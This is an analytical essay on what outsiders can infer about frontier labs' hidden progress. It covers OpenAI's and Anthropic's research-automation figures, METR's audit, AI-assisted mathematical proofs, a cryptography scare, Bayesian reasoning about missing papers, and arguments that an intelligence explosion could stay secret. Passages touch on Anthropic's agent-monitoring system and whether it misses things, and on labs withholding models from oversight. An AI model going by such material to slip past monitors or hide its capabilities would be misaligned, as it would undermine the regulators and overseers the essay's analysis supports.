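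Anthropic published no equivalent figures. Mowshowitz suggests this was for legal reasons. The company had just sold shares to the public, and American securities law made new disclosures risky during its quiet period, which lasted until 14 December. If he is right, Anthropic's silence in those weeks reveals little about its pretraining.

### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI and Anthropic also measured how far AI had taken over their own research. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that AI agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

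These figures measure activity. An agent that spends all night on a failed repair adds as much to the running time as one that finds a better optimiser. "Researcher" also covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that research has other bottlenecks and that the overall pace of research probably won't increase as fast as these figures. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, for example, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown significantly.

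OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, using an AI system to judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. The charts exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly change the reported rates. If 40 of 100 hypothetical tasks succeed, 10 fail and 50 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 80%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

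OpenAI concluded from these measurements that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) called the picture they give "unusually granular". It is far more specific than a general claim that AI helps with research, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks or check how the AI judge rated them.

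They can occasionally work out something that OpenAI didn't state. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing that OpenAI devoted to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the decrease. If A and B are the original amounts for Astra-class and other models, then

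0.172B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592A

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of that computing, although OpenAI had already restricted its training in July, so their usual share may have been different.

### Anthropic's automation index and METR's review

Also in September, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

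Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

The share could also rise without Claude taking over any of people's work. Suppose people lead 100 tasks, and Claude then takes on 35 minor ones that nobody would have bothered with before. If each task counts equally, Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although people still lead 100. Outsiders would need the underlying records to know how much of the increase came about this way.

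Anthropic also reported with the index that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. It said a monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. The rate might be low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed things, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

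METR's 11-week review of Anthropic partially checks the company's account. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores rose about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with the twofold acceleration METR observed. Redwood Research's earlier post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if researchers' labour became about five times as fast. By that reasoning, a real 12-fold speed-up should have produced a much larger acceleration. Staff may have overestimated the benefit, or counted extra work of little value.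 The guess of five could also be too low. The benchmark trend is better evidence than the survey because it doesn't depend on people judging how long their work would have taken without AI.

METR's conclusion about Anthropic also seems to differ from OpenAI's about itself, since OpenAI attributed only a small part of its 2026 improvement to automation. The companies may have progressed in different ways. But METR explained benchmark scores, which include gains from post-training, while OpenAI explained pretraining loss, and AI might help much more with one than with the other.

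### Mathematical results from private models

A mathematical proof is a clearer example of a result released without methods, because anyone with enough expertise or the right software can check it even if the lab says nothing about the model that found it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* instead gives a figure of 706 significant results, perhaps because it counts results rather than manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI said that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). In November, Engadget's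 *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* said that confirming OpenAI's solutions could still take some time.

The release would also distort a count of OpenAI's papers. Strauss and colleagues credited the company with 64 papers over more than five years. Adding 722 manuscripts would make OpenAI look more than ten times as open, although mathematical proofs don't disclose how OpenAI trained the model that wrote them.

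The best-verified result came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. On 20 November 2026, he announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he posted the claim on his own website and that Anthropic took no part in the announcement. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code with a short note instead of a conventional paper.

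The next day, a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which specialists had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. An error is very unlikely because a false step would have to get past all of them. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked the proof on his own computer.

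The certification covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by December no journal had published a complete, human-readable account. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award him the prize. Its rules require a solution to be published and then generally accepted, with a wait of at least two years. Mathematicians were still studying a rival 900-page draft, which Understanding AI says Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

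Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but it can't show who found it. The evidence for Claude's role is mostly Alpöge's account. He says he steered the work toward a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He used an internal version of Claude, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he didn't specify which one in his announcement. Outsiders don't know how much compute the search took or how many attempts failed, so they can't tell whether the result came from a better model or a larger effort.

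The timing suggests rapid progress. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic said in August that it was working on the hypothesis with Claude but didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Alpöge had a proof by mid-November, after about six weeks of work. METR reports that one of Anthropic's internal models finished training in September or October, so he may have had a stronger model than the company had in August. He may instead have found a better approach.

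OpenAI says it has solved another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. It reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on the problem after hearing that rival researchers, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, were close to a solution. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had followed the same route as the two of them. Critics accused OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies. By late November many people considered the solution credible, but it had no formal recognition. Even a correct proof may owe a lot to a large budget or to other people's ideas, and outsiders can't tell how much the model contributed.

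### Mandatory indicators and outside auditors

In September 2026, a group including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton proposed that companies should have to report figures like these. Its other members included Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, all writing in a personal capacity. The group warned that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less, which would leave governments little time to act. Infocom, a Greek news outlet, lists four indicators that the group wanted companies to report:

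- the share of research that AI carries out
- the rate of progress
- how companies allocate their research spending
- the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions

The group also wanted auditors inside the companies that develop the most advanced systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted parts of this idea. OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Pachocki goes further in his essay, proposing that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. According to PYMNTS, he did not set a first limit or a date.

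Of the four indicators, the rate of progress comes closest to what outsiders used to learn from papers, but its usefulness would depend on how labs define it. If each lab reported its newest model's loss, readers would face the same difficulty as with OpenAI's curve. A more useful figure would be the compute a lab's current methods need to reach an older model's loss. If a lab once needed 10²⁵ FLOPs and now needs 5 × 10²³, its methods have become 20 times as efficient at reaching that loss. Rivals would learn the size of the gain but not how to reproduce it. The figure could still mislead, because some methods save more compute in larger models and a lab could tune its training to the test text.

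An auditor could prevent some of this. METR stated that faster growth in compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Readers of OpenAI's curve can't rule out that explanation. METR's findings, published on 5 November, covered models that had finished training as recently as September or October, whereas outsiders had to wait roughly a year for descriptions of GPT-4 and of a method like o1's.

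Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that revealing them would show other developers how to go faster. Labs give similar reasons for withholding papers, so mandatory audits would probably not make those technical details public either.

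Well-chosen indicators, checked by an auditor who can see the training records, could replace papers as evidence of how fast a lab is improving. They might be better evidence, because they could cover unreleased models. But they would be much less useful than papers for finding out why methods work. For example, DeepMind could correct Kaplan's scaling rule because his team had published it, and no efficiency figure would have shown what was wrong with the rule.

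## What missing papers can and cannot show

Audits like METR's are rare, and outsiders without such access often try to learn about a lab's progress from what it doesn't publish. If OpenAI's researchers stopped publishing on reinforcement learning, for example, a reader might suspect that the company had found a technique worth hiding. The more likely OpenAI was to stop publishing anyway, the less its silence supports that suspicion.

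### How much silence should change an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how to revise an estimate in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let B mean that a lab has made a breakthrough on some topic, and S that it has published nothing on that topic. Then

P(B | S) / P(not B | S) = [P(B) / P(not B)] × [P(S | B) / P(S | not B)]

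The first bracket is the prior odds, the observer's odds of a breakthrough before considering the silence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely silence is with a breakthrough than without one.

Take an invented lab that usually publishes its work. An observer starts with a 20% probability that it has made a breakthrough, so the prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose the lab would be silent with probability 0.6 if it had a breakthrough and 0.1 if it didn't. The new odds are

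0.25 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 1.5

which is a probability of 60%. Now suppose the lab hardly ever publishes, and would be silent with probability 0.98 if it had a breakthrough and 0.95 if it didn't. The new odds are

0.25 × 0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 0.258

or about 20.5%. The secretive lab is more likely than the open one to hide a breakthrough, but its silence is almost worthless as evidence because it would probably have been silent in any case.

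In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals and correctly concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He could infer this because physicists had normally published such research.

Frontier labs are now secretive, at least about their flagship models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withheld the parameter counts and training compute of their 2025 flagships, whether or not the models contained anything new. A second or third year of the same silence adds almost no evidence about the labs' internal progress, since a single policy of secrecy explains every omission.

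Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to follow the open or the secretive pattern. Silence then raises their estimate of the probability of a breakthrough from 20% to about 27%, but it raises the probability that the lab is secretive from 50% to about 83%. A decline in a lab's papers is therefore mainly evidence that its publication rules have tightened.

A secretive lab's rare papers can be more informative than its silence. In the example, the lab publishes on the topic with probability 0.02 if it has a breakthrough and 0.05 if it doesn't. A paper would therefore lower the observer's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 20% to about 9%.

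### Topics that disappear

A change in the topics a lab publishes on might still reveal something. If the lab drops one topic but keeps publishing on most others, a general rule against publishing can't explain the gap.

A lab's papers on a topic may also seem to stop for ordinary reasons: the idea failed at scale, the person who cared about it left, or the topic has a new name. The best check is what others are publishing. If universities and open-weight developers have dropped the topic too, the field has probably lost interest. Secrecy is more plausible if others keep getting good results after one lab's papers stop, particularly if that lab is still advertising for specialists.

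Anyone who tracks many topics will also see some disappear for reasons unrelated to a breakthrough. Suppose a lab publishes on 100 topics and has hidden breakthroughs on two. If a topic disappears with probability 0.6 when there is a breakthrough and 0.1 when there isn't, about 11 topics will disappear, and on average only 1.2 of them will hide a breakthrough. A topic is still six times more likely to disappear if there is a breakthrough, just as it was for the open lab. But the probability that a missing topic hides one is 11% instead of 60%, because a breakthrough on any one topic was unlikely to begin with.

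### The encryption scare of November 2026

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced a run of mathematical results but hadn't mentioned factoring large numbers. A fast way to do this would break RSA, a widely used encryption method. That month, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy asked on BBC Radio 4 why the most important problem was missing, and said that some people wondered whether the companies had already solved it, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI-labs zitten op 'bom' onder versleuteling van banken*, a Dutch news report.

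A lab that had broken RSA would almost certainly keep quiet at first, because an announcement would endanger banks and websites. A lab that had tried and failed, or had never tried, would probably keep quiet too, so silence is almost no evidence either way. The other mathematical results were a better reason to worry, because they made it more plausible that an AI system could solve such a problem.

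Other clues were much stronger. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that he was "virtually certain" that the labs had one or more cryptographic "bombshells", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that on 29 November an Anthropic engineer drew attention to a new group of researchers preparing to review code-breaking discoveries. Hours later, an organiser of a cryptography workshop at MIT changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". The original title would have made no sense if Anthropic had no results.

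None of this showed which encryption method was at risk. A rumour spread that a lab had cracked RSA. Elon Musk said he had heard it from a few people, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into it. Aaronson had repeated rumours about fast factoring without knowing how much to believe them, and later struck out the comment. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the labs' silence had made the situation "a clown show".

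On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, a different method meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result was an algorithm that would in theory solve some of the problems behind two new encryption standards faster than known methods, but only on a quantum computer and for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), that it found the results using unreleased Claude models. People who had inferred that Anthropic was holding back work on cryptography were right, but the papers did not support the further inference about RSA.

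The labs may be holding back more. Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though these posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) says it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research, since the NSA referred to more than one company. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" but he couldn't yet give all the details (quoted in La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

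The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* traces the alarm to vague employee posts, researchers' claims to have seen the findings, and worried talk among cryptographers. So most of the useful information came from people who knew something, and very little from the absence of papers.

### Authors who stop publishing

If a well-known researcher suddenly stops publishing, they may be working on something secret. They may also have become a manager, moved to a product team or gone on leave. At Google DeepMind, a noncompete clause can keep a departing researcher from joining a rival for up to a year, so a researcher who has stopped publishing may not be working at all.

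Gaps also arise by chance. If a researcher averages one paper a year and the papers appear at random times, the chance of publishing none in a given year is e⁻¹, or about 37%. In a lab with 50 such researchers, about 18 would publish nothing in an ordinary year.

It would be more striking if a whole team stopped publishing than if one researcher did. If five people work separately and each average one paper a year, the chance that none of them publishes in a given year is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. But colleagues often write together, and if all five normally sign the same paper, the chance is 37%. An observer should therefore count the team's projects rather than its members.

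Staff profiles and conference programmes can show whether a lab's past authors still work there and what they do. If a team has stayed together but stopped publishing while colleagues working on other topics still publish, the lab is probably keeping the team's work private. This doesn't show that the work succeeded, because a lab that considers a problem valuable may impose secrecy when the project starts, years before anyone solves it.

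### A changing mix of topics, or a return to openness

A shift in a lab's papers from training methods to safety does not show that the lab is withholding methods, because it may have hired more safety researchers. If it publishes 30 methods papers a year while its safety papers rise from 10 to 30, methods fall from 75% of its output to 50%, even though it withholds no more than before. The number of methods papers is a better guide to secrecy than their share, and comparing that number with the number of people working on methods is better still. A fall in papers from a growing methods team would be hard to explain without secrecy or a move to product work.

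A lab could also publish as many methods papers as before but stop reporting tests on large models. To tell secrecy from a lack of chips, an observer could check whether the same researchers used to report larger tests.

A lab's sudden return to openness is even harder to interpret. The lab may have replaced the published method with something better, which would suggest progress. Or its rivals may have found the method too, so the lab has lost its lead and gives up nothing by publishing. An embargo may also have ended, or managers may want to attract recruits. A paper that compares its method only with year-old models was probably written some time ago. If other developers had already published the idea, a lost lead is the more likely explanation. If nobody had, and the lab's next model is much better, the lab may well have moved on to a better method.

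Strauss and colleagues sorted only the safety papers by topic, so their data can't show how reliable these signals are. A fair test would start with methods whose history is now partly known, such as the reasoning work behind o1, and check whether the lab's papers on the subject became rarer before the release. It would also have to count the cases where a topic or author disappeared from a lab's publications without any hidden progress, or it would find only the cases where the signal was right.

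### The case that rapid progress could stay hidden

The most important thing a lab could conceal is a sharp acceleration of its own progress. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over most AI research and rapidly build better versions of themselves, a process they call an intelligence explosion. They disagree about whether outsiders would notice.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, thinks labs could keep their most important methods private. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs" of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that companies now make nearly all frontier algorithmic progress and that "the leading labs have stopped publishing their advances". He therefore expected a few American labs to pull far ahead, with secret methods as useful as having 10 or 100 times as much compute. He assumes methods become about 3.2 times as efficient each year, so a 10-fold advantage equals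 two years of progress and a 100-fold advantage equals four.

He believes labs can protect such a lead because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the key details of a breakthrough. He compares the labs to quantitative trading firms, which keep their strategies private even though an employee could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation.

Aschenbrenner's essay is a forecast, and he had a financial interest in the subject. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes that the essay relies on "lots of speculation and projection" and that he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally as capable as people. He thought labs were guarding their secrets very badly in 2024, so he was arguing that concealment was possible, not that it was already working. The best open-weight models were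 only about four to seven months behind in 2026, which is some evidence against a lead of several years. But that comparison leaves out unreleased models, and distillation may have kept the gap small.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why a lab might stop releasing its best models. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, using it to build the next model may be worth more than selling access to it. The lab that is furthest ahead gains the most from this, so its lead grows. Releasing the model would also let competitors use it to catch up.

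Their evidence that labs already hold models back is weaker, as they acknowledge. Besides GPT-4, they cite Voice Engine, a speech-generation system that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and first made public in early 2024. They attribute the delay partly to caution. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that a model can remain private for many months, but not that a lab has concealed an acceleration in its progress.

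Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, comes closer to what Stix and colleagues describe. It says its one goal and only product is a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably never release the models it builds along the way. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from its silence, because it would be silent whether it was close to success or had made no progress.

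Regulators may know little more than other outsiders. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most legal obligations begin when a company releases a system, and internal use does not alert the authorities in the way a release does.

### The objections

Competition is one reason to doubt that a lab could hide rapid progress for long. In the SemiAnalysis study of open models, Cloutier and colleagues claimed that rivals catch up faster in each new era and that nothing stays secret forever. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* makes the related point that cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do, and that some Chinese developers reportedly find it far cheaper to stay one or two steps behind and copy.

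A leading lab is harder to copy when it releases nothing. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access, and they may not know which result to aim for. Competition may force labs to improve the products they sell, but several of them could still be making rapid progress with private models.

A second objection is that labs need to sell their best models to pay for chips. This objection looked stronger before the autumn of 2026. Mathur (2026) reports in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* that Anthropic says it has paused the general release of new frontier models, but advises readers to take the companies' claims of restraint "with a pinch of salt". The Algorithmic Bridge expects ordinary customers to lose access to the frontier altogether, because a clever user might extract dangerous discoveries from even a well-guarded model. Labs could still earn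 money from weaker models. But Anthropic announced its pause, so outsiders know that it is holding something back, even if they don't know how good it is.

Staff may also talk. Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, says he assumes that American AI labs are "fully penetrated" and that China receives their research every night (quoted in *lock down the labs*). Aschenbrenner gives more specific reasons for concern, including that thousands of employees have access to important secrets and that there are almost no background checks.

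Leaks revealed that OpenAI had a reasoning project and that Anthropic had results in cryptography, but they revealed much less about what the labs had found. Spies have no reason to publish what they learn, so the Chinese government could learn a secret that remains unknown to people who read AI papers.

*speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argues that staff will matter less as AI systems take over the work. A company can monitor AI workers completely and erase their memories, and a small group of people could direct thousands of them, which might eventually make secrecy much easier. This had not happened at Anthropic by August 2026, when Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and people still supervised that work.

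The best objection may be that labs have an incentive to advertise. Good results attract investors, customers and recruits, and labs have kept publishing results while withholding methods. If a lab normally boasts about its successes, silence may even be evidence against a breakthrough. For example, if it would stay silent about its results with probability 0.3 after a breakthrough and 0.8 otherwise, silence should lower an observer's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 20% to about 9%. Du Sautoy's argument reached the opposite conclusion because breaking RSA is one of the few successes that a lab would be afraid to advertise.

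*speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggests that a lab might also hide an acceleration for fear of provoking its rivals or its government. The post considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely but plausible. It adds that an employee who raised the alarm might not be believed, because people so often exaggerate what AI can do. A commenter replies that logs, internal papers or correspondence would be more convincing.

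Large data centres are easier to see because satellite photographs show them under construction, and an analyst might notice that a company has far more chips than its public products require. But from outside, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs internal research agents. If the acceleration came mainly from better methods, the lab might not need a new building.

If progress became very fast, it would be hard to follow through a lab's papers, even if the lab had no wish to hide anything. An intelligence explosion might last only a few months, much shorter than the publication lags for GPT-4 and o1.
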